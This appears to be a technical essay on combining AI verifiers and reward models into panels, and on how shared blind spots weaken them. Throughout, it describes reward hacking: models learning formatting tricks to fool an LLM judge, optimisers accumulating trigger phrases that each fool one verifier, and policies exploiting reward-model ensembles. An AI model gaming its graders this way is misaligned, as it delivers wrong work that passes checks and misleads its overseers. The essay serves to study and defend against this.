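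These figures depend on which correlation between errors is used in the formula. An earlier version of Chen's analysis used the ordinary correlation, 0.53, instead of the latent correlation, 0.78, which the formula requires. The predicted rate of joint failure was therefore only 0.16%, which made the observed rate look 32 times too high.

Chen's models answered questions, while verifiers accept or reject existing outputs. The proof applies to both because it holds for any errors that either occur or do not. For a panel, the relevant errors are acceptances of outputs known to be wrong. The measured 5.2%, which is the share of problems that no model solved, does not directly apply to verifiers. A model that cannot solve a problem may still notice a mistake in a proposed solution, and a model that would have solved it may accept a plausible wrong solution.

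Another difference is that models can all be wrong without agreeing. In Kohli's data, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but they gave the same wrong label on 29 of these and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22. A verifier that can only accept or reject can be wrong about a wrong output only by accepting it, so verifiers that all err on that output must agree.

Joint failures also depend on the form of the task. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark in multiple-choice and free-response form. On every multiple-choice question, at least one model was right, but every model was wrong on 10 of the free-response questions. Five language models graded the free responses, so an error that the graders shared could also appear as a joint failure. Although a verdict is also a choice between fixed options, the multiple-choice result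 gives little reason to expect that a small panel will avoid joint failures. In a pool of dozens of models, a few lucky guesses are enough to prevent one, but three verifiers guessing at random between two options would all be wrong one time in eight.

### When complete agreement is suspicious

If verifiers' errors are strongly shared, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval with one dissent. This happens in the four-verifier version of the blind-spot example. The table assumes that the verifiers reject correct attempts independently, at the usual 5% rate.

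| Approvals out of four | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 | 21 | 89% |
| Three | 34 | 1 | 3% |
| Four | 163 | 24 | 13% |

An attempt with one dissent is almost certainly outside the blind spot, since every verifier accepts everything inside it. Outside the blind spot, three verifiers rarely all accept a wrong attempt. The dissent therefore rules out the main cause of the panel's errors, which outweighs the doubt it casts on the attempt itself. This effect does not appear with only three verifiers, where 29% of attempts with one dissent are wrong, compared with 12% of those with none.

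Li and Hai show that in the hidden-score model, each additional approval makes it more likely that the output is correct if errors are equally correlated on correct and wrong outputs. If errors are more strongly correlated on wrong outputs, the evidence for correctness can be strongest before all the verifiers approve and then weaken with further approvals, particularly in large panels. A single correlation computed over all outputs would hide the difference between the two correlations. In the example with three verifiers, it would be 0.25, although the correlation is 0.28 on wrong attempts and zero on correct ones.

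Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, had described the same effect in police identity parades, where a witness tries to pick the perpetrator out of a line of people. In their model, the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent before any witness is heard. A witness normally picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. One parade in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks unlike everyone else, and each witness in it picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether the suspect is guilty or not.

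If three witnesses all pick the suspect, the probability of guilt rises to about 94%, the highest that unanimous identification can produce. With ten witnesses, it falls to about 59%. Ten people are unlikely to all pick the suspect in a fair identity parade, even if the suspect is guilty, so their agreement is mostly evidence that the parade was biased. Gunn and colleagues connect this with an ancient Jewish rule that a court had to acquit a defendant it unanimously found guilty of a capital crime.

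The numbers in a verifier panel are usually less extreme, because a good verifier accepts a correct program far more than 52% of the time. A long run of approvals is therefore unremarkable when the program is correct. Gunn and colleagues also assume that a biased parade provides no information. In a related example about testing whether a Roman pot was made in Britain or Italy, they note that if a faulty test still distinguishes slightly between the two origins, confidence falls as positive results accumulate but eventually rises again.

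Existing data on language models do not show a reversal. In Kohli's experiment, the majority was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and on 63.1% of the rest. Li and Hai also found nearly equal average correlations on correct and wrong outputs, although individual pairs of models differed. Agreement was still good evidence of correctness in these experiments, but much weaker evidence than independence would imply.

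Even when unanimity signals a blind spot, the designer should not adopt a rule that accepts a program with three approvals but rejects one with four. An optimiser could earn reward under that rule by making a correct program fail one verifier. Checking some unanimous acceptances by a more trusted method avoids this incentive.

### Panels that beat their members

A panel can outperform its best member even when the judges' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each, to check labels on 12,726 artificial product listings in four languages. Each judge decided whether a listing supported, contradicted or left open a claim about the product, such as its colour. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.36, which leaves 2.6 effective votes. The majority still agreed with the reference labels on 95.0%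 of listings, about three percentage points more than the best single judge.

The design of the reference labels favoured the panel. When the panel's majority agreed with the label that a listing's generator had assigned, as it did in 88.9% of cases, Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without human review. An expert audited 400 of these labels and overturned 12. After weighting the sample, Scarinci and colleagues estimated an error rate of 2.4%. Each such error counted the panel as right when it was wrong, and any judge who had disagreed with it as wrong. The panel's real lead over its best member is therefore at most the reported three points.

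The audit supports unanimity more directly. None of the 12 overturned labels came from the 100 audited cases in which all 21 judges agreed. Zero errors in 100 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3% among unanimous labels, which is still well below the 9.1% that Kohli found.

Further evidence for panels comes from a method in which the members solve problems instead of judging solutions. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) started with twelve solutions that one model had written for each problem. To choose among them, Liu had several independently trained models each solve the problem once without seeing the candidates, then selected the answer that most of these models agreed on. Liu compared this method with reward models, which are trained to score solutions. Process reward models, a common type, score each step.

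On MATH-500, consensus chose a correct answer for 96.6% of problems, a statistically significant improvement over the two process reward models, which scored 92.8% and 94.6%. Consensus also scored slightly higher than the best reward model, which judged whole solutions and scored 95.6%, but that difference could be due to chance. On GPQA, consensus scored 35.9%, higher than all four trained verifiers, although its lead over the better process reward model could also be due to chance.

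The correlation between Liu's models in being right or wrong was 0.47, higher than in Kohli's panel. By the formula, a jury of four would have only 1.7 effective votes. It worked because the models could be wrong in different ways. Let s be the probability that a model which is wrong gives the most common wrong answer. Liu's formula for the rate at which all M models agree on the same wrong answer is

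(rate at which all M models are wrong) · s^M.

If four models are all wrong on 10% of problems and s is 0.3, they give the same wrong answer on less than 0.1% of problems. In the experiments, this rate was 0.4% on MATH-500, zero on two smaller sets of competition problems, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro is a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, so a wrong answer can only be one of the listed options.

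This factor doesn't help when verifiers can only accept or reject, because all those that misjudge a wrong output accept it, which makes s equal to 1. The designer can sometimes recover the advantage by having the panel members solve the task themselves and comparing their answers with the output. In the coding example, they could write their own programs and run them on a common set of inputs. Liu tried a version of this on short programming tasks, counting two programs as agreeing if they gave the same results. When the programs all agreed, 95.2% passed held-out tests, compared with 52.9% when they split.

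Consensus is also limited by the problems its members can solve. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA. The panel's consensus was right on just 37% of all the GPQA questions, while the best model in Chen's experiment answered 85% of a subset correctly, so stronger solvers might agree on fewer wrong answers. In some of the unanimous mistakes on GPQA, Liu found that every model had applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

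These studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Liu compared consensus with other ways of choosing an answer, and acknowledged that voting does not beat the strongest member when the members' abilities are very unequal. Kohli compared the panel with its best member, which a designer can identify only with labelled data. Where such data exist and one verifier is clearly better than the others, the weaker ones can overrule it in a majority vote.

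This does not explain why the panel of Scarinci and colleagues beat its best member when Kohli's did not. The judges of product listings also varied widely in accuracy, from 76% to 92%. The two panels had similar numbers of effective votes, so that measure alone would not have predicted which one would beat its best member. Higher accuracy cannot be the whole reason either, because on a different task, choosing the better of two answers, Kohli's panel was right 92.7% of the time and still did worse than a member that scored 95.5%. How Scarinci and colleagues constructed their reference labels may account for some of the difference, and the tasks may account for the rest.

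### How to count joint errors

The designer needs a sample of outputs from the system that the panel will judge, on the tasks where the panel will be used. A more trusted method, such as an exhaustive test or an expert review, then labels each output as correct or wrong. The sample should contain many wrong outputs, because only these can reveal false acceptances. It should not consist mainly of obvious failures, because every verifier will reject them and the panel will look safer than it is. Outputs that at least one verifier accepts are more informative, but if the designer deliberately adds more of them, the designer must give them less weight when calculating error rates.

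Every verifier must judge every output, even if the panel will later run in sequence and stop at the first rejection. The results form a table with one row per output and one column per verifier. The designer should split the table into correct and wrong outputs before computing anything, because shared false rejections discard correct outputs, while shared false acceptances let wrong ones through.

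From the wrong outputs the designer can compute:

- each verifier's false acceptance rate;
- the share that each pair of verifiers accepts, and the correlation of their errors;
- the number of outputs that exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n verifiers accept.

The last of these gives the false acceptance rate of every k-of-n rule by addition. When k = n, that rate is the joint false acceptance rate. The same count on correct outputs gives the rate at which each rule accepts good work. The designer can put both rates into the expected-loss formula for choosing a threshold without assuming independence. Following Li and Hai, the designer should choose the threshold on one half of the sample and measure its loss on the other, because the rule that looks best on a small sample may do so by luck.

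In the blind-spot example, the designer would find about 24 joint false acceptances among 800 wrong attempts. If the verifiers' errors were independent, multiplying their three individual rates would predict 0.8, and a count near 24 would be almost impossible. Shared error has therefore increased the joint rate thirtyfold. The designer should report an exact binomial confidence interval for the joint rate, as Chen does for joint failures. Here the interval runs from about 1.9% to 4.4%.

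Direct counting takes more data than estimating a correlation. Kohli's figure for effective votes settled after about 200 items. To show with 95% confidence that the joint false acceptance rate is below 1%, a designer needs about 300 wrong outputs, none of which all the verifiers accept. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A high correlation on a small sample is therefore a useful early warning, because the designer can replace a verifier before paying for thousands of labels. But a low correlation cannot substitute for the count, because a rare shared blind spot barely affects it. If only 0.5% of wrong attempts fooled all three verifiers in the example, the correlation would be 0.05 and the panel would appear to have 2.7 effective votes out of three, but it would still accept about six times as many wrong attempts as independence predicts.

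Someone should then read every joint false acceptance, first checking that its label is right. A correct output that the trusted method has mislabelled as wrong will usually pass all the verifiers and look like a shared error. If the method mislabelled two of the 200 correct attempts, they would add about 1.7 apparent joint acceptances, twice the number that independent verifiers would produce by chance. The genuine cases may have a common cause that the designer can repair, such as an input that no test covers. After any repair, the panel needs a new sample, since the old one no longer provides an independent test. It also needs one whenever training has changed the model that produces the outputs, because wrong attempts that all the verifiers accept may have become more common.

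## What an optimiser does to a panel

Under unanimity, a wrong output earns reward only if every verifier accepts it, so further search for reward leads to these outputs. In the coding example with the 3% blind spot, a single verifier accepts 80 wrong attempts, 24 of which lie in the blind spot. Requiring all three verifiers to accept removes nearly all of the other 56.

Suppose the agent keeps attempting a task that it cannot solve. If f is the joint false acceptance rate and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K wrong attempts passes is

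1 − (1 − f)^K.

| Wrong attempts | One verifier | Three independent verifiers | Three with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 20 | 88% | 2% | 46% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10% | 95% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | nearly 100% |

On average, the first false success comes after 10 attempts with one verifier, 1,000 with three independent verifiers and 33 with three that share the blind spot. A designer who wrongly assumed independence would expect the panel to multiply the number of attempts by 100, but it would multiply it by only about three.

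### Which exploits still pay

These figures describe random sampling. An optimiser that learns can also make one kind of output more common, so the reward for each kind matters. The next table shows the average reward for wrong outputs that exploit a flaw in one, two or all three verifiers. Any verifier without the flaw accepts such an output 10% of the time, independently of the others. The first row shows an ordinary attempt by the untrained agent, which is correct one time in five.

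| Output | One flawed verifier alone | Mean of three verdicts | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempt | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Exploits one verifier | 1 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Exploits two verifiers | 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Exploits all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the reward is the mean verdict of three verifiers, fooling one of them earns more than an ordinary attempt, so training favours the exploit. Under a majority rule, fooling one verifier earns slightly less than an ordinary attempt, but fooling two earns the full reward. Under unanimity, fooling one or two verifiers earns less than an ordinary attempt. No voting rule helps against a flaw that all three verifiers share.

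Some real exploits seem to depend on a single verifier. In *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), a model answering factual questions learned to use headers, bullet points and bold type, which led a GPT-4o judge to mark wrong answers as correct. Only 6.7% of the answers it marked correct contained the reference answer. The developers replaced their training judge with a simpler one, rather than adding a second, and never saw the behaviour again. A second judge without the flaw would probably also have blocked it.

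One output can fool every verifier even if they share no flaw, because it can exploit a different flaw in each. Suppose each of three verifiers accepts any output that contains a particular phrase, different for each verifier, and otherwise accepts wrong outputs 10% of the time, independently of the others. If each phrase appears independently in 5% of outputs, only one output in 8,000 contains all three. But the optimiser can acquire the phrases one at a time, because each raises a wrong output's chance of unanimous acceptance tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, then 10% and finally 100%.

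On tasks the agent solves one time in five, a wrong output with one or two of the phrases earns less reward than an ordinary attempt, so training discourages it. On tasks the agent cannot solve, even one phrase earns more than the average attempt. A unanimous panel is therefore most vulnerable to combined exploits on the hardest tasks.

### Why learning is worse than sampling

In blind sampling, each attempt has the same 3% chance of landing in the blind spot, but in training, a false acceptance makes similar outputs more likely on later attempts.

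Suppose a group-relative algorithm makes eight attempts at a task that the agent cannot solve. With the blind spot, the panel accepts at least one attempt in about 22% of such groups. If it accepts exactly one, that attempt has an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. The +2.6 exceeds the +1.7 in the earlier example, where the verifier accepted two of eight, because a rarer success is further from the group's mean. When the panel rejects all eight, every advantage is zero, so all the learning on an unsolvable task comes from false acceptances.

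The increase can be fast. If each round of training doubled the odds that an output falls in the blind spot, the share of such outputs would grow from 3% to about half after five rounds and 97% after ten. The real rate depends on the step size and on how easily the model can learn the pattern.

Training reinforces correct attempts too, if there are any. But the unanimous panel of three rejects 14% of correct attempts, so a correct attempt earns 0.86 on average, while a wrong one in the blind spot always earns 1. Training therefore favours the blind spot even over correct work if the agent can reach it reliably. With a unanimous panel of ten that shares the blind spot, a correct attempt would earn only 0.60 on average. The difference shrinks if the agent can learn to avoid whatever causes the false rejections. It nearly disappears under a majority of three, which accepts 99% of correct attempts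 but also rewards exploits that fool any two members.

### Early evidence from reward-model ensembles

The first experiments with panels in language-model training used ensembles of reward models. A reward model learns from human comparisons of responses to give each response a score, and an ensemble is a group of these models that score the same response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ensembles prevent the true score from falling while the reward climbs.

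A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement. It labelled pairs of responses, and smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, learned from its labels. Each ensemble had five members that started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, but with different random seeds. The reward was the members' mean score, their minimum score, or the mean minus a penalty based on the variance instead of the standard deviation.

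Coste and colleagues first used best-of-K sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt. The ensembles raised the final true score by up to about 30% compared with the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons. With these labels, the true score eventually fell when responses were selected by the ensemble's mean score, but not when they were selected by its minimum or penalised mean.

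Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The minimum and the penalised mean reduced gaming but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Stopping gaming with a single reward model required a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. During training on mislabelled data, the variance between members rose about 2.5-fold with the mean but only about 20% with the penalised mean. This suggests that the mean let the policy exploit errors peculiar to individual members.

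Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They tested whether members that differ from pretraining onwards protect better than members that differ only in fine-tuning. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times per task, which produced 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing factually accurate summaries. For the first two, the reward models learned from human preferences.

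The reward models had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary held-out data, but when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues also had the largest reward models choose among candidate summaries, and used a still larger reward model to compare each chosen summary with one from the starting model. The larger model rated the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had made the choice, 87.3% when an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning had made it, and 90% when the members differed in pretraining.

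Under reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score sometimes fell while the reward kept rising. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. But several exploits still worked against every kind of ensemble, because all the members rewarded them. Training raised the share of assistant answers written as lists from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50%. It also doubled the length of the Reddit summaries and the amount they copied from the post. When the reward was factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely.

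Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can move the policy far from the data the ensemble's members learned from. Disagreement among the members is a useful sign of uncertainty near that data, but the policy can reach a region where they all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Because the members agree there, a penalty for disagreement has no effect.

Two differences in method may help explain why this result was more negative. Coste and colleagues tracked performance over a fixed number of training steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues gave the optimiser more time by training roughly to convergence at each penalty strength. Eisenstein and colleagues also used several real exploits instead of relying only on a score. They found that a PaLM 2 evaluator not trained on the preference data detected more gaming than the evaluator that was.

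Later work built ensembles that need less computation, without changing this basic result. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used one 1.3-billion-parameter network with three separate output layers and took the lowest of the three scores as the reward. A 6.7-billion-parameter model supplied the true score. On that score, a policy trained against a single reward model improved and then declined. A policy trained with the three output layers did better, about as well as one trained with three separate reward models. Both ensembles started from the same pretrained model, so this does not contradict the advantage of different pretraining. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on another reward-model design, other researchers found that separate output layers protected less well than separate low-rank adapters, which are small sets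 of trainable weights added inside the network.

### Shared error and disagreement

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put the difference between shared and individual errors into mathematical form. In the simplest version of their model, judge j gives an output the score

quality + c + uⱼ,

where c is an error common to all the judges and uⱼ is an error of judge j alone. Both vary from output to output, average to zero and are independent of each other. For n judges,

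variance of the error in the mean score = Var(c) + Var(u)/n,

expected disagreement = [(n − 1)/n] · Var(u),

where disagreement is the variance between the judges' scores for one output. Averaging shrinks the individual errors but leaves the common error untouched, and disagreement does not reflect the common error at all.

If two panels have three judges each, and each judge's error has a variance of 1, their accuracy depends on how much of that variance the judges share. In the first panel, 0.1 is common to all three judges and 0.9 is individual, so the mean score has an error variance of 0.4 and the judges' disagreement is 0.6. In the second, the proportions are reversed. That panel appears more consistent, with a disagreement of only 0.07, but it is much less accurate, because its mean score has an error variance of 0.93.

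Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal the common error. Suppose all the judges score long answers highly. Long answers may be better, or the judges may all overrate them. Adding an amount to an output's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Distinguishing the two explanations therefore requires evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about how the errors arise.

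They then ask how far the common error can mislead a search. An optimiser draws K outputs and keeps the one with the highest mean score. Apart from any constant offset, the expected amount by which this score exceeds the output's true quality is at most

√(2 · v · log K),

where log is the natural logarithm and v bounds the spread of the error in the mean score. For normally distributed errors, v is simply the variance of that error. The expected loss in quality, compared with the best of the K outputs, is at most twice this amount.

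With K = 32 and errors of variance 1, the bound on the overstatement is 2.6 for one judge, 1.3 for four independent judges and 2.1 for four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation removes more than half of the reduction that four independent judges would give. Raising K from 10 to 10,000 only doubles the bound.

A unanimous panel can still be unsafe against a long search, despite this slow growth. The theorem applies to mean scores and to averages with fixed weights. Its limit on overstated quality also holds for the minimum score, because the minimum never exceeds the mean. Its limit on lost quality does not, because one judge's unfairly low score can eliminate the best output. For accept-or-reject verdicts, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one joint false acceptance, which reached 95% after 100 attempts in the blind-spot example.

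The theorem also assumes that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution. If the search adapts to earlier scores, this must remain true after each adaptation. Training can break that condition because it makes outputs with large errors more common.

In simulations that met the assumptions, the bounds held but were loose, and the loss in quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. Afrin and Shihab then tested four real reward models from three model families, using another reward model as the reference for quality. The panel had only about 1.5 effective votes. Going from one judge to four reduced the overstatement after 32 candidates from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The loss in quality fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first generator and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second, so the panel was better at reducing inflated scores than at finding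 good outputs.

The test that bears most directly on unanimity used five judges and 120 school-level mathematics problems with known answers. For each problem, a small model wrote 32 candidate solutions. Selecting the candidate with the highest mean score gave a correct solution for 12 problems, compared with 13 for the highest minimum score and 9 for the best single judge's score. The model solved only about 3% of the problems per attempt, so the experiment had little power to detect a difference between the rules.

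Estimating the common error from outside the panel is also difficult. If a designer uses one imperfect judge as the standard of quality, that judge's errors appear in every panel member's estimated error and look like shared error. Two references with unrelated errors would solve this. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, the correlation between their scores was 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. They also derived a guarantee that a designer could calculate from data, but with 80 pairs of outputs it was too wide to be useful. They estimate that a precise guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

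### Exploits that work on many tasks

How joint false acceptances affect training depends on their number and on whether the same exploit works on many tasks. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested this with a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model had 101,706 parameters and learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each question, the verifier accepted the right answer and one chosen wrong answer. This fixed its false acceptance rate, and the experimenters varied only how many questions had the same accepted wrong answer.

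Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the answers that the verifier accepted were wrong. When each accepted wrong answer worked on only one question, training reduced that share to 2.5%. When one wrong answer worked on all 64 questions, the share ended at 16%, although the ten runs varied widely. With a sampled group-relative algorithm, the share fell by 10 percentage points for the single-question exploits and rose by 66 points for the universal one.

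This happens because one set of parameters produces the answers to all the questions. If the model gives the same wrong answer to two questions and the verifier accepts it on only one, the acceptance makes that answer more likely on both, and the rejection makes it less likely on both. Rejections outweigh acceptances for a narrow exploit, while a universal exploit is never rejected. When the experimenters gave each question its own copy of the model, the number of questions sharing an exploit no longer mattered.

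Li and colleagues derive a rough condition for which effect wins. If the model gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every question, training tends to make it more common when

share of questions on which the verifier accepts it > share of all outputs that the verifier accepts.

In the coding example, the unanimous panel with the blind spot accepts about 20% of attempts at first. By this condition, training would promote a shortcut that passes on half the tasks until the panel accepted half of all attempts, and then discourage it. The condition describes only one of several effects of about equal size, so it indicates a tendency but cannot predict the final result. At the largest step sizes, training amplified even the narrow exploits.

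In the same experiment, Li and colleagues started with a verifier that had both universal and narrow errors and compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. The trained model's true accuracy was 98.7% when the universal error was removed and 90.9% when narrow ones were. With triple the learning rate, the difference was 38 percentage points. The panel's 24 joint false acceptances in the coding example could be 24 unrelated mistakes or one mistake repeated across 24 tasks, and the repeated mistake would be more urgent to fix. That priority is extrapolated from a tiny model, a single verifier and errors that the experimenters planted.

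### Requiring a second judge to agree

*MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a 2026 student project by Budianu and Bejar at Stanford University, combined two different kinds of verifier under a unanimity rule. In Countdown, a model must combine given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. The training method, MaxRL, gives rare successes extra weight. When one of sixteen attempts succeeds, for example, it gets a weight of 15 and each failure gets −1. A single false acceptance on a hard problem can therefore have a large effect.

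Budianu and Bejar started with an exact verifier and flipped 10% of its verdicts at random. When all sixteen attempts at a problem are wrong, this verifier has an 81% chance of accepting at least one. They replayed recorded attempts and calculated that false acceptances would receive 30.8% of the training weight. That share fell to 4.0% when a simulated judge with a 10% error rate also had to accept the answer. It was 12.4% with a real judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers and rejected about 6% of the correct ones.

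The students give a formula for the joint false acceptance rate when the two verifiers' errors are correlated:

ρ · p + (1 − ρ) · p · q,

where p and q are the two verifiers' rates and ρ measures how strongly their errors coincide. When the two rates are equal, ρ is the ordinary correlation from the blind-spot example. If ρ is 1, the second judge does nothing.

This evidence is mostly offline. Budianu and Bejar trained a language model on the flipped verdicts without the second judge. They trained with a simulated second judge only on a toy problem with 48 prompts and 12 possible answers to each. The simulated judge raised accuracy from 46% to 59% when 10% of verdicts were flipped, but lowered it from 67% to 64% when none were, because it sometimes rejected correct answers. The verifier's errors were random, so a model could not learn to trigger them. The project shows that a second judge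 can filter out noise, but it does not test whether one can stop an exploit.

### Unanimity inside reinforcement learning

There is therefore little direct evidence about unanimity as a training reward. In the closest experiments, Coste and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues took the minimum score of several reward models. None of the experiments described here trained a language model on a reward that required acceptance from every verifier in a panel of different kinds, such as a test suite and a model judge.

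The evidence on the minimum is also mixed. When Coste and colleagues mislabelled part of the training data, using the minimum prevented a decline that occurred with the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse overall than other ways of combining scores, though the differences were usually small. Both results are weak evidence about a panel of dissimilar verifiers, because the members of these ensembles were near copies of one another.

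A more informative experiment would use the exact arithmetic checker from the study by Egashira and colleagues. The experimenters could make three faulty copies, each with its own trigger phrase plus one that all three share, and reward the model only when all three accept its output. If the reasoning above is right, the model should learn the shared trigger rather than the separate ones, provided it produces the shared phrase often enough at the start. The experiment would also show whether training can get the model to combine the three separate triggers in one output, particularly on problems it cannot yet solve.

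## Choosing verifiers that fail in different ways

No voting rule protects a panel against a flaw that all its members share, so the choice of members matters at least as much as the rule. One approach is to have different people or companies build the verifiers without consulting each other. Software engineers proposed the same approach in the 1970s and called it N-version programming. Several teams write a program from one specification, and the system runs every version on each input and uses the output that most of them agree on. This makes the system far more reliable if the teams make unrelated mistakes.

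### Programs written apart that failed together

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted reference program. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs.

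At least two programs failed on 1,255 inputs, however, and eight failed at once on two of these. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have coincided on about 127 inputs. The average pair of programs failed together on 13 inputs, about 36 times as many as their individual failure rates would predict. Pairing programs from different universities did not solve the problem, because all the common faults in the preliminary analysis occurred at both.

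Some of these faults were simple misconceptions. To test whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer checked for an angle of zero and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also gives a line. Because the rest of their programs differed, this fault made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times. Whenever the second failed, the first did too. Other shared faults rarely caused failures on the same input. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers only in borderline cases, and several programs failed together because of this eight times.

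Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson called some of their statements inaccurate in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A recent replication, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), supports the main finding. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to AI coding agents, combining 23 models with three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

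Using a different agent or language often made no difference. In 158 pairs from different agent systems, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common fault was again a geometry mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many calculated the circle through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

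Voting still helped, as a majority of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program. But one program failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting that one program. The worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

### Why hard inputs make failures coincide

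Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their authors never influence each other. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If we pick two programmers at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

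The squared mean is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent, and the variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs. Since a variance cannot be negative, two programs drawn from the same population fail together, on average over all possible pairs, at least as often as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard.

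Suppose half of all programs fail on 1% of inputs, and only 0.5% of programs fail on each of the rest. The mean failure rate is then 0.995%, and its square is about 0.01%. The actual rate of joint failure is

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² = 0.25%,

which is about 25 times the independent figure. A third program reduces the rate only to 0.125%, because nearly all the inputs on which two programs fail are hard ones, where the third also fails half the time. Independence would predict a rate of one in a million for three programs.

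The more reliability the designer wants, the more extra programs this uneven difficulty requires. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on one input in 5,000. If programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with uneven difficulty it takes seventeen. On inputs where more than half of all programs fail, adding programs to a majority vote makes failure more likely.

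The same mathematics applies to a panel if x is a wrong output and θ(x) is the share of verifiers of a given kind that would accept it. In the coding example, θ is 1 for wrong attempts in the blind spot and 0.072 for other wrong attempts. The variance of θ is 0.025, which raises the rate at which two verifiers both accept a wrong attempt from 1% to 3.5%.

A designer can do better by drawing the verifiers from different populations. If θ for one kind of verifier is θ₁ and for another θ₂, the rate at which one of each fails together is

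E[θ₁] · E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance can be zero or negative. Suppose a second kind of program also has a hard 1% of inputs, but a different 1%. Two programs, one of each kind, would then fail together on about 0.007% of inputs, 34 times less often than two of the same kind, even though each program is no more reliable on its own. The designer should therefore look for verifiers that tend to fail on different outputs, and building them separately helps only if it has that effect.

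### What separately built verifiers still share

Counts of joint errors are the best evidence about a panel, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failure rates must be extremely low. A designer should therefore also list what the verifiers have in common.

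Language models from different developers learn from much of the same text and can share weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which model judges received responses containing only a single symbol or a stock phrase that introduces reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of these empty responses, Qwen2.5-72B 67% and GPT-4o 15%, although the three models come from different companies. A model from another family is still better than a second run of the same one, and different pretraining also helped the reward-model ensembles. Verifiers that use different methods of checking can have even fewer weaknesses in common. In another study in the survey, simple patterns worked up to 78% of the time against verifiers that write out their judgement, but verifiers trained to classify answers directly resisted them. A test suite differs even more, since a persuasive comment does not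 change what the code computes.

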